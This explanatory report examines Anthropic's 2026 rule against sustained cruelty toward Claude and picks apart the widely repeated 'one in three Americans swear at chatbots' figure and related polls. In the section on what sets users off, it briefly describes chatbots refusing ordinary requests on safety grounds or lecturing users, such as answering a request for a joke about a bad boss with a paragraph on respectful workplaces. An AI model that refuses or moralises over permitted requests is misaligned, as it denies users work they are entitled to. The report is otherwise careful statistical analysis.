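# How People Treat AI Chatbots, and How Many Claude Users Anthropic's 2026 Ban on Cruelty Could Affect

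## The rule against cruelty to Claude and the claim that one in three Americans swear at chatbots

Claude is a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic. People chat with it on Claude.ai, write software with it in Claude Code, or use it in other companies' products. Anthropic publishes a Usage Policy that lists what users may not do with the models, and revises it about once a year. Nearly all of the list concerns harm to people, through means such as weapons, fraud and surveillance. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a revision that also prohibits cruelty toward the models, and the new clause took effect on 12 November.

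A week after that, the consumer technology site Tom's Guide mentioned the clause alongside a research finding that one in three Americans swear at AI chatbots. This does not mean that a third of the country had just broken a rule, though a reader could easily conclude that. The conclusion is wrong because of both what the clause prohibits and what the figure measures.

### The text of the clause and its limits

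Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to engage in "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This one-line rule is the last of nine items under a heading about cruel, abusive and psychologically harmful conduct, after items on suicide, eating disorders, intimate images and harassment. Its threshold for a violation is much higher than that of the item on bullying people, which forbids users to shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully or harass individuals and does not require the behavior to be repeated or needless.

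The clause applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services. This includes individuals on Claude.ai and Claude Code, developers and businesses that build on the models, customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers, and "the end users of products or services integrating Claude". A shopper who insults a store's help bot is therefore covered if the bot runs on Claude. The shopper may have no way of knowing that it does, because Anthropic requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not which one.

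Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules and puts abusive behavior toward the models at the very end of its opening summary. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as limiting the ban to "extreme cases" in which users "repeatedly act cruelly toward our models, with no discernible purpose", meaning no reason that someone reading the conversation could make out. Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026) quotes the list of what stays permitted: "common versions of user frustration", pushback (arguing with an answer or rejecting it), dark creative themes, and the testing and study of models. Goa's own examples of permitted behavior are swearing at a bot that has just broken a piece of software and writing a torture scene.

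These limits are in the announcement but not in the policy. The cruelty clause includes no exceptions, although other parts of the policy do. The section on computer networks ends by permitting authorized security research, and the section on surveillance ends by permitting journalism and content moderation, among other things. The announcement is good evidence of how Anthropic intends to apply the cruelty rule now, but the company could apply it more broadly later without changing its wording.

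A message exempt from this clause can still break others. Trying to trick Claude into harmful output (jailbreaking) without Anthropic's authorization breaks a separate rule, and so does an erotic chat, even if the user is polite.

### "Sustained", "needless", "abusive or cruel"

The words "sustained" and "needless" both qualify what follows them, so conduct breaks the rule only if it meets every condition. The chats described here are invented.

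If a user opened Claude every evening for two weeks, asked for nothing, and sent forty messages a night calling it worthless vermin, that would be sustained cruelty on any reading of the rule. A user who types "you fucking idiot, I said CSV" after the third wrong file format and then goes back to work falls outside the rule, and would probably still fall outside it after doing the same thing a week later. Between these cases, the clause sets no number of messages and leaves open whether ten short outbursts in ten chats count the same as one long tirade.

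Whether cruelty is "needless" depends on its purpose. Anthropic exempts a novelist who spends fifty messages having a jailer torment a captive android played by Claude, and a tester who sends a thousand scripted insults to see whether the answers get worse. The clause does apply to a user who spends fifty messages describing torments to Claude only to watch it apologize. Amusement is harder to classify, because someone who does this for fun has a purpose of a sort. But if fun counted, the clause would apply to almost no one, so Anthropic presumably has in mind purposes such as work, art or research. The purpose also has to be clear from the text, but an unannounced tester and a bully can send identical messages.

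"Abusive or cruel" describes how a person treats the model, and profanity is a poor guide to it. A user who calmly tells Claude every day that deletion is its punishment for stupidity, and orders it to beg, fits the clause well without swearing. Someone who writes "wrong, do it again" thirty times in an afternoon may be tiresome but is only pushing back. "Holy shit, that fixed it" is praise, yet a study that searches messages for swear words will pick it up and can miss the user who orders Claude to beg.

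### What Anthropic can do to a user who breaks the rule

Anthropic's main response to such conduct is a feature it introduced in August 2025, which lets Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end a chat. Roth reported the launch for The Verge in *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’*. According to Goa, Claude first declines the request and tries to steer the conversation elsewhere, several times if necessary. If the user persists, Claude can end the conversation as a last resort. It does not do so when the user seems at risk of harming themselves or someone else.

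The penalty is light, because a user whose chat has ended can start a new one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). Anthropic said in 2025 that "the vast majority of users" would never see Claude close a conversation. This is probably true, given how the feature works, but Goa found no published figures on how often Claude ends chats, from 2025 or with the new policy, so nobody outside the company can check.

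Anthropic's rule is a precaution based on uncertainty and does not rest on a claim that Claude can suffer. According to EconoTimes, the company is still uncertain about the moral status of Claude and similar models. In 2025 it began research on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration, and it introduced Claude's ability to end conversations as part of that work.

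Press reports disagree about whether cruelty to Claude can lead to anything worse than a closed chat. The Daily Beast headlined its story *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026), and The Decoder reported in its headline that being mean to Claude could now get an account suspended. On the technology forum Slashdot, CubicleZombie (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* that repeated cruelty could bring account restrictions. But Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, pointed out that the available wording does not explicitly mention banning anyone, and cited a reply on X that closing chats would remain the primary measure.

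Anthropic can suspend or close an account over sustained cruelty to Claude, and by the policy's wording it needs only to suspect a violation. Near the top of the policy, in a passage that covers every prohibition in it, Anthropic writes that if it suspects a violation it "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". Nothing exempts the cruelty clause. Sood is right that the clause doesn't mention bans, but hardly any clause in the policy has its own penalty, because the general passage covers them all.

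Anthropic often uses that general power. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Those bans all predate the cruelty clause, so the figure can't be used to predict how often Anthropic will ban accounts for cruelty.

The Decoder's headline is thus accurate about what Anthropic may do but misleading about what it has said it will ordinarily do. Wojcik (2026) read the new rules after they took effect and reached much the same view in *Calling Claude a clanker probably won't cost you your account*, which says that using "clanker", a slang insult for robots, might get a user's chat closed. EconoTimes describes closing the chat as the primary response on Claude.ai and Claude Code, which leaves out the shopper using the store's help bot. That shopper may also have no Anthropic account to lose, and any measure would presumably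 fall on the store.

### What "one in three" could mean

The Tom's Guide article, *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* (Caswell, 2026), appeared on 19 November 2026 with a warning in its headline that "1 in 3 Americans could be in for a surprise". Its summary cited research finding that "1 in 3 Americans swear at AI chatbots". The research is an analysis of chat messages by the company Searchable, which put the figure at 33%. A Taiwanese news report, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), had already covered the figure and the rule together on 13 November, the day after the clause took effect. It also reported that Searchable's chief executive, Chris Donnelly, supported the new policy.

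Outlets word the claim differently. Two days before Caswell's article, Cawley (2026) wrote in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, on the technology site TechRadar, that a third of US chatbot users "have sworn at or insulted" their chatbots. This is a weaker claim, because not all Americans use chatbots, so a third of users is fewer people than a third of Americans. It also includes people who swore at a chatbot only once, whereas "swear" suggests a habit, and people who insulted a chatbot without swearing.

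More serious confusion comes from mixing up three quantities: how many people have ever sworn at a chatbot, how many messages to chatbots are hostile, and how many people are persistently cruel to chatbots. A share of users counts everyone who did something at least once in the period, and counts them equally whether they did it once or every day. A message rate counts messages (or conversations, or words), so a single prolific abuser can raise it.

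Suppose that 1,000 people send 300 messages each over a year, 300,000 in all. In one scenario, 330 people each lose their temper and swear once. In another, 990 people never swear and the other ten send only purposeless abuse.

| | 330 people swear once each | Ten people send only abuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of users who swore or were abusive | 33% | 1% |
| Hostile messages as a share of all messages | 0.11% | 1% |
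| Persistently cruel people | 0 | 10 |

Nobody breaks Anthropic's rule in the year with the alarming headline. The year with ten plausible violators has a message rate nine times higher, but its headline would be about one person in a hundred.

Even if very few messages contain swearing, a large share of users can have sworn at least once, because people send so many messages. If each message has a probability *p* of containing a swear word, the probability that a person swears at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at one in 1,000, that is 33% for 400 messages and 86% for 2,000. Some people swear more than others, which lowers the share somewhat for any given average rate because the swearing is concentrated among fewer people. But for a fixed group of people, the share who have ever sworn can only rise as researchers watch for longer, and it will tend to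 be higher among heavy users than occasional ones. Such a figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers and how much people used chatbots during it.

Coverage of Searchable's analysis contains a second 33 percent figure that is easy to confuse with the first. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026), an article from a radio station in Washington State, reports that one in three Americans has sworn at ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and that men use 33 percent more derogatory language with chatbots than women do. The second figure compares how much derogatory language men and women use, so it doesn't measure how many men swear. It would be true if men used four derogatory words for every three that women used in the same amount of typing, and a small number of very abusive men could account for the whole difference.

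Anthropic's clause applies only to the people in the bottom row of the table, and researchers can't tell how many there are from a share of users or a message rate. To count them, researchers have to follow the same people across many messages, see whether the hostility recurs, and judge whether it was aimed at the chatbot and whether it served any purpose. The one-in-three figure is at most a loose upper limit on their number, and a search for swearing and insults could still miss a user who calmly makes Claude beg.

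## The message study behind the one-in-three figure

In its analysis *How mean are Americans to AI chatbots*, Searchable used message logs to count what people had typed or said to chatbots, and did not ask them about it afterwards. *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), a story on the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, describes the material as 8 million messages to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from September 2025 to September 2026. The two results that made the news, as quoted by NEWStalk 870, were that 33% of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted one of the three chatbots in the past year, and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words (about one in 520) that Americans typed or said to them were derogatory.

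### Who sent the messages

24 Канал reports that users voluntarily exchanged the messages with the chatbots. That is true of nearly every chatbot message, so the wording is probably a translation error, and users had presumably volunteered to share their messages with researchers. If so, Searchable used an opt-in panel, whose members may differ from the public.

The breakdowns in the results also suggest a panel. 24 Канал mentions differences by sex, age and education, but a message such as a recipe request doesn't reveal the user's education. Someone must have asked users for these details or guessed them from their messages, and guessing would add errors. 葉 calls the messages anonymous, but Searchable must still have known which ones came from the same person to calculate a share of users.

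The 33% could be too high or too low because the study relied on volunteers. People who know that strangers will read their chats may hold back, unless they shared chats from before they signed up. But people who join such panels may use chatbots more than most, which would give them more occasions to lose their temper.

NEWStalk 870, 24 Канал and 葉 all report the results without saying how many people sent the messages, which is a more serious gap. Eight million messages could come from 8,000 people who sent 1,000 each, or from 400,000 people who sent 20 each. If everyone were equally likely to swear in any given message, the 33% figure would fit either a rate of one hostile message in 2,500 in the first case or one in 50 in the second.

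Collecting more messages also doesn't reduce the bias from using volunteers. Sampling error is unlikely to be the main problem, because a random sample of 8,000 users would be enough to estimate the 33% figure to within about one percentage point.

Disclosing all this takes little space. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study with no known link to Searchable, reports on its front page that 73,852 people in the United States joined an opt-in panel, that its figures cover 65,689 adults, and that the researchers analyzed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Readers can calculate from this that the average adult had about 52 conversations, or one a week. The three reports on Searchable's study don't give enough information for the same calculation.

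24 Канал calls Searchable an analytics platform but does not explain what it sells. It quotes Searchable's heads of content and digital PR on the results, which suggests that publicity was at least part of the study's purpose. The numbers could still be right, but a company that wants coverage has reason to prefer a striking yearly total to a table of how often each user swore. Rankings of states and cities also give local media a reason to run the story.

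### What counted as derogatory

NEWStalk 870 explains the 19.1 as the number of "swear words or slurs" in every 10,000 words sent to a chatbot. The 33% covers people who swore at a chatbot or insulted it, so the two figures may measure different things. For example, "You are useless and you have wasted my whole morning" is an insult but contains no swear word or slur. A user who wrote only that might be included in the 33% without adding to the 19.1.

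Counting swear words can also overstate hostility. A woman who pastes in a string of furious texts from her ex-husband and asks how to answer them could add a dozen swear words to the total without being rude to anyone. A translator working on a gangster film would add hundreds. The phrase "sworn at" implies that Searchable separated such cases from hostility toward the chatbot, at least for the 33%. A plain word search could not do that. To do it across 8 million messages, Searchable would have needed a toxicity classifier, which is software that labels text as hostile or offensive with some error, or an AI model to read each message in context.

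The accounts by NEWStalk 870, 24 Канал and 葉 don't include the word list or the test for whether the chatbot was the target. Mild words such as "damn", "crap" and "stupid" are common, so a list that includes them will yield a much higher share of users than one limited to stronger language. A single "damn" in a whole year could put someone in the 33%.

The three accounts also combine Claude's users with those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so readers can't tell whether people swear at Claude more or less than at the others.

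### One average, two very different groups of users

If Searchable's 33% and 19.1 figures count the same behavior, a minority of users do all the swearing, though the figures don't show how unevenly they share it. For example, 1,000 users who each type 10,000 words a year would type 19,100 derogatory words in total at Searchable's rate, or about 19 each. But by the 33% figure, 670 of them would never have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, so the other 330 would have typed all 19,100.

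They could have done so in many ways. The table compares an even split with a very lopsided one.

| | Many mild swearers | A few heavy abusers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with no derogatory words | 670 | 670 |
| People with a modest number | 330, about 58 words each | 310, about 12 words each |
| People with a very large number | 0 | 20, with 764 words each |
| Share of users who swore or insulted | 33% | 33% |
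| Derogatory words per 10,000 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Both of Searchable's headline numbers are the same under the even and lopsided splits. With the even split, a typical swearer types about one derogatory word a week. With the lopsided split, most swearers type one a month, while 20 people average two a day all year.

The lopsided proportions come from real chat data on fiction, not abuse. InternetUA's *Вчені знайшли найдивнішого користувача ChatGPT* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 500,000 ChatGPT conversations in which 2% of users generated over 80% of the fiction. One of them spent months having the chatbot write about pregnant characters from a single video game. Fiction and abuse differ, but chatbots are always available and don't get tired, so a person with a fixation can keep at either for a very long time. The distribution of abuse therefore seems more likely to be close to the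 lopsided column than to an even split, but confirming this would require figures for individual users.

Only those 20 people are at any real risk of breaking Anthropic's cruelty rule. Some of them may simply swear constantly, whoever they are talking to, and also do a lot of ordinary work with the chatbot.

### Men, Nevada and the middle-aged

The 33% gap between men and women in derogatory language is small in absolute terms. If both sexes typed the same number of words, an overall rate of 19.1 per 10,000 words would mean about 21.8 for men and 16.4 for women, a difference of roughly five words. 葉 also reports that users aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24, without giving the rates. One possible explanation is that people in mid-career use chatbots more for work with deadlines, so a wrong answer may matter more to them.

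Nevada had the highest state rate, at 22.7 per 10,000 words, and New Jersey was the most polite, at about half that rate. Las Vegas was the rudest city. Most Nevadans live in or around Las Vegas, so the state and city results are nearly the same finding.

A few people can skew a state ranking like this one, and chance would put some state first even if Americans everywhere were equally rude. Nevada has about 1% of the US population. If the study had 20,000 participants, roughly 200 would be Nevadans, and at 10,000 words each they would have typed 2 million words. At the national rate, 3,820 of those words would be derogatory, and at Nevada's rate, 4,540. The difference is 720 words, fewer than one of the heavy abusers in the table types in a year. One such participant could therefore put Nevada first even if everyone else in the state were average. A larger sample would make this less likely,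 which is another reason the missing number of participants matters.

### What set people off

葉 reports that 52% of the hostile messages came after a chatbot had failed to follow instructions, given a wrong or made-up answer, or misunderstood the request. In a typical case, a user might ask for 200 words, get 600, ask again, get 550, and tell the chatbot to learn to fucking count. Another 8% came after the chatbot refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user, as might happen when someone asks for a joke about a bad boss and gets a paragraph on respectful workplaces.

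This fits the idea that most swearing at chatbots is frustration with a tool that isn't working, which Anthropic says it will tolerate. It is some of the more useful evidence in the study, because the 33% figure doesn't show why people are hostile. But 葉's account doesn't include the method for deciding what caused each outburst. An angry message that follows a wrong answer isn't always about the answer, since a user who spends an hour tormenting the chatbot for fun will eventually do so right after it makes a mistake.

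The remaining 40% of the hostile messages have no explanation in the coverage. They may include jokes, habitual swearing, messages sent in a bad mood, and messages whose cause Searchable could not identify. Most messages from people who are cruel to chatbots for the sake of cruelty would also be in this group. A researcher interested in the cruelty rule would therefore want to examine these messages first, but the 40% is not the share of needless abuse.

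The figures also don't show whether people mind mistakes more than refusals. Out of 100 hostile messages, 52 followed a failure of some kind and eight followed a refusal or a lecture, but chatbots may fail far more often than they refuse. If failures were ten times as common, a refusal would draw about one and a half times as many hostile messages as a failure, on average.

### Do chatbots fix fewer problems for rude users?

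Searchable also found that complaints to a chatbot ended worse when they contained swearing. The most detailed numbers come from Searchable staff quoted in 24 Канал.

| By the end of the conversation | Complaints with swearing | Calm, clear corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot fixed the problem | 31% | 41% |
| The problem remained | 35% | 24% |
| Neither (the remainder) | 34% | 35% |

葉 gives different figures, reporting that chatbots solved 24% of problems when users were insulting and 35% when they weren't. 24 Канал uses the same percentages for problems that remained, with 35% remaining when users were insulting and 24% when they weren't. The simplest explanation is that 葉, or a report that 葉 relied on, mixed up the figures. But 24% and 35% could also be the shares that chatbots fixed in their very next reply, before further attempts raised them to 31% and 41%, in which case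 the overlap is a coincidence. 24 Канал's version is safer to use because it is more complete and comes from a direct quotation. In both versions, the gap in fixed problems is about ten percentage points.

Several writers took this to mean that swearing makes chatbots perform worse. Caddy (2026) wrote in the headline of a TechRadar article, *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?*, that research suggests being rude to AI "makes it less likely to fix your problems". 24 Канал went further, claiming in its page summary that the study had proved that rudeness directly makes answers less accurate. NEWStalk 870 told readers that chatbots have feelings and perform worse when abused.

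The study can't show any of this, because people don't swear at random. They swear when a problem is hard, after the chatbot has already failed several times, and hard problems are less likely to end well whatever the user's tone. A difference in difficulty could produce the whole gap. Suppose that chatbots fix 51% of easy problems and 21% of hard ones, and that tone has no effect at all. Suppose also that calm users complain about easy problems two-thirds of the time, while for swearing users two-thirds of the problems are hard. The results for 300 complaints of each kind would be:

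| | Calm complaints | Complaints with swearing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problems | 200, of which chatbots fix 102 | 100, of which chatbots fix 51 |
| Hard problems | 100, of which chatbots fix 21 | 200, of which chatbots fix 42 |
| Total fixed | 123 of 300, or 41% | 93 of 300, or 31% |

These rates exactly match those in 24 Канал, and swearing has harmed no one. The numbers for easy and hard problems are invented, and the true gap may be due partly to difficulty and partly to something else.

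That something else may be information. Searchable's staff compared complaints that contained swearing with corrections that were both calm and clear. A chatbot can learn what to change from "You got the year wrong, it should be 1987", but not from "are you fucking kidding me". It can learn the same thing from "you got the fucking year wrong, it should be 1987", which might work just as well as the polite version. If so, describing the error would help, and swearing while doing so would be harmless. Quitting could matter too, because a user who is angry enough to swear may be about to close the window, which gives the chatbot fewer chances to get it right.

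To separate the effect of tone from that of difficulty, researchers have to give a chatbot the same problem in polite and rude wording and compare the answers. Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (2025) describes one such experiment from 2025, in which rude prompts got more accurate answers.

The fix rates also suit the company's message. According to 葉, Searchable chief executive Donnelly expects Anthropic's rule to improve users' experience with chatbots and help stop demeaning behavior from spreading to how people treat each other. The study has no data on how its participants treat other people, so the idea that rudeness spreads is Donnelly's opinion.

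### How users became Americans and a log became a survey

Searchable's 33% is the share of chatbot users who swore at or insulted a chatbot. If 49% of US adults use chatbots, as TechSpot reported from a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), then about 16% of adults (0.33 × 0.49), or one in six, have done so. "One in three Americans" would be true of adults only if about two-thirds of chatbot users had done it.

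The 16% is a rough figure. It depends on Searchable's volunteers being typical of all chatbot users, and they may not be. Searchable also covered only three chatbots, while Pew asked about chatbots in general. Chatbot use may have grown since the February survey, but even if 60% of adults now used chatbots, the result would be only 20%.

Many outlets nonetheless switched from describing users to describing Americans, sometimes on the same page. CNews' *Каждый третий пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026), a Russian report that cites the British technology site The Register, refers to users in its headline and Americans in the summary just below it. The wording also changed in other ways.

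| Date in 2026 | Source | Who | What they do or did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 November | CNews, headline | Every third user from the US | Swears at and insults AI |
| 13 November | CNews, summary | More than a third of Americans | Are rude to chatbots from time to time |
| 13 November | 葉, headline | Nearly a third of US users | Curse at AI bots |
| 17 November | Cawley, headline | A third of US chatbot users | Have sworn at or insulted their chatbots |
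| 18 November | 24 Канал, opening | A third of users | Regularly swear at or insult chatbots |
| 19 November | Caswell, summary | 1 in 3 Americans | Swear at AI chatbots |
| 2 December | NEWStalk 870, summary | One in three Americans | Has sworn at ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude |

Cawley's headline is the closest to what Searchable found. 24 Канал cites TechRadar, which published Cawley's article, but it wrote that users "regularly" swear, not that they "have sworn", and left out that they were American. The change to "regularly" matters because that word is much closer to the "sustained" in Anthropic's rule. CNews's headline describes people as both swearing at chatbots and insulting them, whereas Searchable counted anyone who had done either.

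NEWStalk 870's article gives both the correct and incorrect versions of the figure. It quotes Searchable on "American AI chatbot users" and repeats this in its list of results, but the summary that search engines display says "One in three Americans". The article also says that Anthropic is warning users not to swear, which is wrong because the company has said that ordinary frustration is exempt.

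NEWStalk 870 also lists the results under the heading "Key findings from the survey", a few lines above its explanation that Searchable counted swear words in messages. 葉 uses a Chinese word, 調查, that can mean either a survey or an investigation, so the confusion there may be only in translation. English readers who see the word "survey" will assume that a pollster chose a cross-section of the public and that a third of them admitted to swearing. They may then suspect that the real number is higher, since some people would be too embarrassed to admit it. Searchable had the participants' messages, so it didn't rely on them to remember or admit to swearing, but they apparently weren't a cross-section of the public.

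## What people say in surveys about swearing at chatbots

Searchable counted what people typed, while other companies and pollsters have asked people how they treat chatbots. The survey results range from 6% of German users who said they had insulted a chatbot to nearly 70% of users in a chatbot vendor's survey who said they had sworn at one. Three of the four main surveys date from 2024, when only a third of US adults used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, so they are better evidence of how people treated chatbots then than now.

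### Who asked what

The highest figure comes from Tidio, which sells a customer-service chatbot called Lyro. Fokina reports in *Helpful or Hopeless?* that nearly 70% of users had sworn at a chatbot out of frustration. The survey was about customer-service bots. Tidio recruited about 1,000 internet users and 300 business owners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and Hotjar, a tool for running surveys on websites. Fokina says the results reflect 2025 but doesn't give the wording of the question.

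Talker Research surveyed 2,000 Americans online in June 2024 for Talker News. Respondents chose the description that best fitted how they deal with AI, voice assistants and automated services. Of these, 44% said they were polite, 25% said they were to the point, and 7% chose "I'm sometimes impolite", described in the questionnaire as swearing or being abrupt. The other 24% chose none of these. In a separate question, 27% of respondents, including 34% of men and 20% of women, agreed that it is fine to be rude to or shout at "things like Alexa/AI" because they have no feelings.

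The lowest figure is in Bitkom's *Duzen oder siezen, loben oder schimpfen?* (2024), a press release from the German digital industry association. Its polling arm telephoned 1,005 people aged 16 and over between late April and late May 2024. Interviewers asked whether they had ever used an AI such as ChatGPT and, if so, how they spoke to it. Six percent said they had insulted it at some point (9% of men and 3% of women).

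heise online's *Men insult AI bots* treats the 6% as a share of all 1,005 respondents. It is more likely a share of the 46% who had used AI, because Bitkom asked only them how they spoke to it. That makes about 28 people. If heise online is right, the number is about 60, or 13% of users.

A December 2024 survey by Future, which owns TechRadar, asked about politeness rather than swearing. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports that 67% of AI users in the US and 71% in the UK said they were polite to AI. The survey had 510 American and 518 British respondents, about half of whom used AI. Among the American users who weren't polite, two-fifths saw no point in politeness and the rest wanted to keep their requests short. Neither reason implies hostility, so the 33% of American users who weren't polite can't be taken as the share who are abusive.

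Newer polls also tend to ask about manners. YouGov asked Americans in 2025 how often they say "please" or "thank you" to AI, and 35% answered always or often. It then surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries on the subject in June and July 2025. According to KnowTechie's *Americans rank near the bottom in AI politeness, reports study*, 43% were regularly polite and 17% never were. Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* puts the American figure at 32.3%, the second lowest after Denmark.

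Three polls from 2026 cover narrower or less clearly described groups. In March, Talker Research surveyed 2,000 US office workers who had used AI for the training company TripleTen, and 86% reported saying "please" and "thank you" to it. IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026) reports a poll by the greeting-card company Moonpig in which 23% of 1,500 UK adults said they thank AI tools. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) reports a third poll, in which 70% said they use either phrase.

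| Survey and date | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tidio, 2025, from Fokina | 1,300 internet users and business owners | Had sworn at a chatbot out of frustration | Nearly 70% |
| Talker Research, June 2024 | 2,000 Americans | Sometimes swear or are abrupt | 7% |
| Talker Research, June 2024 | The same 2,000 | Think rudeness to AI is acceptable | 27% (men 34%, women 20%) |
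| Bitkom, April–May 2024 | 1,005 people in Germany, 46% of them AI users | Had insulted their AI bot | 6%, probably of users (men 9%, women 3%) |
| Future, December 2024, from TechRadar | 510 people in the US, 518 in the UK | Are polite to AI | 67% of US users, 71% of UK users |
| YouGov, 2025 | Americans | Always or often say "please" or "thank you" | 35% |
| YouGov, June–July 2025, from KnowTechie | Over 12,000 AI users in 17 countries | Regularly say "please" or "thank you" | 43% |
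| Moonpig, published February 2026, from IT Brief UK | 1,500 UK adults | Thank AI tools | 23% |
| Talker Research for TripleTen, March 2026 | 2,000 US office workers who had used AI | Say "please" and "thank you" | 86% (every time: 27%) |
| Published November 2026, from Moore | Britons | Say "please" or "thank you" | 70% |

### Why the figures run from 6% to 70%

Most of the gap probably comes from how the pollsters put the question and which kind of chatbot people had in mind.

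Both surveys could miss people who rarely swear at chatbots. Suppose a woman says "please" to ChatGPT every working day but once called it a fucking moron. Talker Research had respondents choose one description of themselves, and she would reasonably choose "polite", which would leave her out of the 7% who see rudeness as their style. Bitkom did record things that people had done only once, but its interviewers asked how people speak to AI, so she might describe her usual habits and forget the insult.

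Poll results on manners can change a lot with wording. In Talker Research's 2026 survey, 86% of office workers say "please" and "thank you" but only 27% do so every time, so a headline could use either figure. Future's survey has also been reported with different figures. TWICE's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* reports that just over 55% of its respondents were consistently polite, rather than 67% or 71%. Counting non-users as impolite doesn't explain the difference, because that would lower the figure to about a third. The 55% must come from a different question or a stricter definition.

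Tidio's respondents were also thinking of a more annoying kind of chatbot. Half of the reasons they gave for contacting one were technical support (24%), billing (15%) or cancelling a service (11%). People with these reasons often have a problem before the chat begins and may already be angry with the company, unlike most people who ask ChatGPT to write a birthday poem. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, only 27% would be willing to try a customer-service chatbot again after a bad experience. Such bots probably attract more swearing than general assistants do, but a pollster would have to ask the same people about both to measure the difference.

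People can also swear at a chatbot out loud. A customer who shouts "oh, for fuck's sake" at the screen and then types "speak to an agent" could truthfully tell Tidio that they had sworn at a chatbot. The swearing wouldn't appear in the message logs, so researchers studying those logs would miss it, as would Anthropic if the bot ran on Claude.

The difference between swearing and insults doesn't fully explain why the surveys' results vary. Bitkom's figure may be lower than Tidio's partly because Bitkom reported insults and Tidio reported swearing, and plenty of people who type "this is bullshit" would never call the chatbot names. But Searchable counted people who had done either, which should give a higher figure than swearing alone, and its figure was 33%, less than half of Tidio's.

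The time period also doesn't explain much of the gap between Tidio and Bitkom, because both reported whether people had *ever* done it. "Ever" may cover a longer period for Tidio, since some companies had service bots long before ChatGPT. ChatGPT was only about 18 months old when Bitkom's interviewers called, so for its users "ever" meant little more than the "past year" that Searchable used.

Surveys that include people who don't use AI will find less rudeness, but correcting for this doesn't close the gap. Bitkom's figure rises to 13% at most. In Talker Research's 2024 survey, 7% of Americans chose "sometimes impolite". If all of them used chatbots, and a third of all respondents did, that would be 21% of chatbot users. This is probably too high, because 76% of respondents chose one of the three styles. Unless the online panel used chatbots far more than the public did, many of them must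 have been thinking of Alexa or an automated phone line.

### Samples, embarrassment and sponsors

Bitkom describes its telephone sample as representative. Most of the other surveys relied on people who take surveys online, often for a reward. Mechanical Turk workers spend a lot of time on computers and may have come across more bad chatbots than most people. The office workers in the TripleTen survey were even less typical, since 60% said they held upper leadership positions. That affects the result, because 78% of top executives thought courtesy to AI was important, compared with 46% of ordinary staff.

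Some online respondents also give false answers. Kaye, in *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?*, describes a survey by the AI company Inflection that listed a made-up household device among the products people might have used. Of roughly 1,300 people who started the survey, 64 (about 5%) claimed to have used the device in the past week, and Kaye removed them.

False answers of this kind hardly affect a figure like Tidio's 70%, and Tidio included an attention check. But they would seriously distort a survey about sustained abuse. If 0.5% of users were persistently cruel to chatbots and 5% of respondents answered yes or no at random, the survey would report about 3%, six times the true share, and most of the people who said yes would have answered at random to get paid. To estimate how many people Anthropic's rule might affect, a pollster would need very good screening, or message logs to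 check the answers against.

Embarrassment has the opposite effect. People generally admit less to a stranger on the phone than on a web form, which may have lowered Bitkom's figure. The wording of a question can also make it easier or harder to admit something. "Out of frustration" gives people an excuse, if Tidio used those words in its question, while agreeing with "I'm sometimes impolite" means admitting a small character flaw. Still, embarrassment is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Talker Research also got a low figure using an online form.

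Tidio has an interest in its result. Fokina argues that customers hate bad chatbots, not chatbots in general, and recommends Lyro as a good one. A high rate of swearing helps that argument as long as most customers are also satisfied, and 75% said they were satisfied with their latest chat. Tidio's interest is a reason to want to see the exact wording of the question before relying on the 70% figure, but it isn't evidence that Tidio invented anything. Bitkom represents technology companies and might have preferred to play down hostility to AI, but it put the insults in the subheading of its press release.

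### Approving of rudeness and being rude

In Talker Research's 2024 survey, almost four times as many people accepted rudeness to AI as said they were sometimes rude to it. These answers are consistent, because what people accept can differ from what they do. Someone may think shouting at Alexa is no worse than kicking a vending machine but never do it because Alexa works well enough for them, while someone else may think it childish and still do it when a chatbot loses their booking.

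The statement that 27% agreed with also combined a judgment with a reason, so someone who thinks rudeness is fine but isn't sure that AI has no feelings had no good answer. It covered only being rude or shouting, so it doesn't measure how many people would accept two weeks of nightly cruelty.

YouGov has asked about something closer to that. Four days after Anthropic announced its rule, YouGov's *Do you support or oppose AI chatbot companies banning users* (2026) asked people in Britain about bans for "sustained abusive or cruel behaviour towards the chatbot". YouGov's earlier *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots* (2025) put that question to 3,516 US adults. Both polls are about what people ought to do or what companies should be allowed to do. Someone who supports the ban could still swear at Claude, and would probably not expect the ban to apply to them.

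### Polite people who swear

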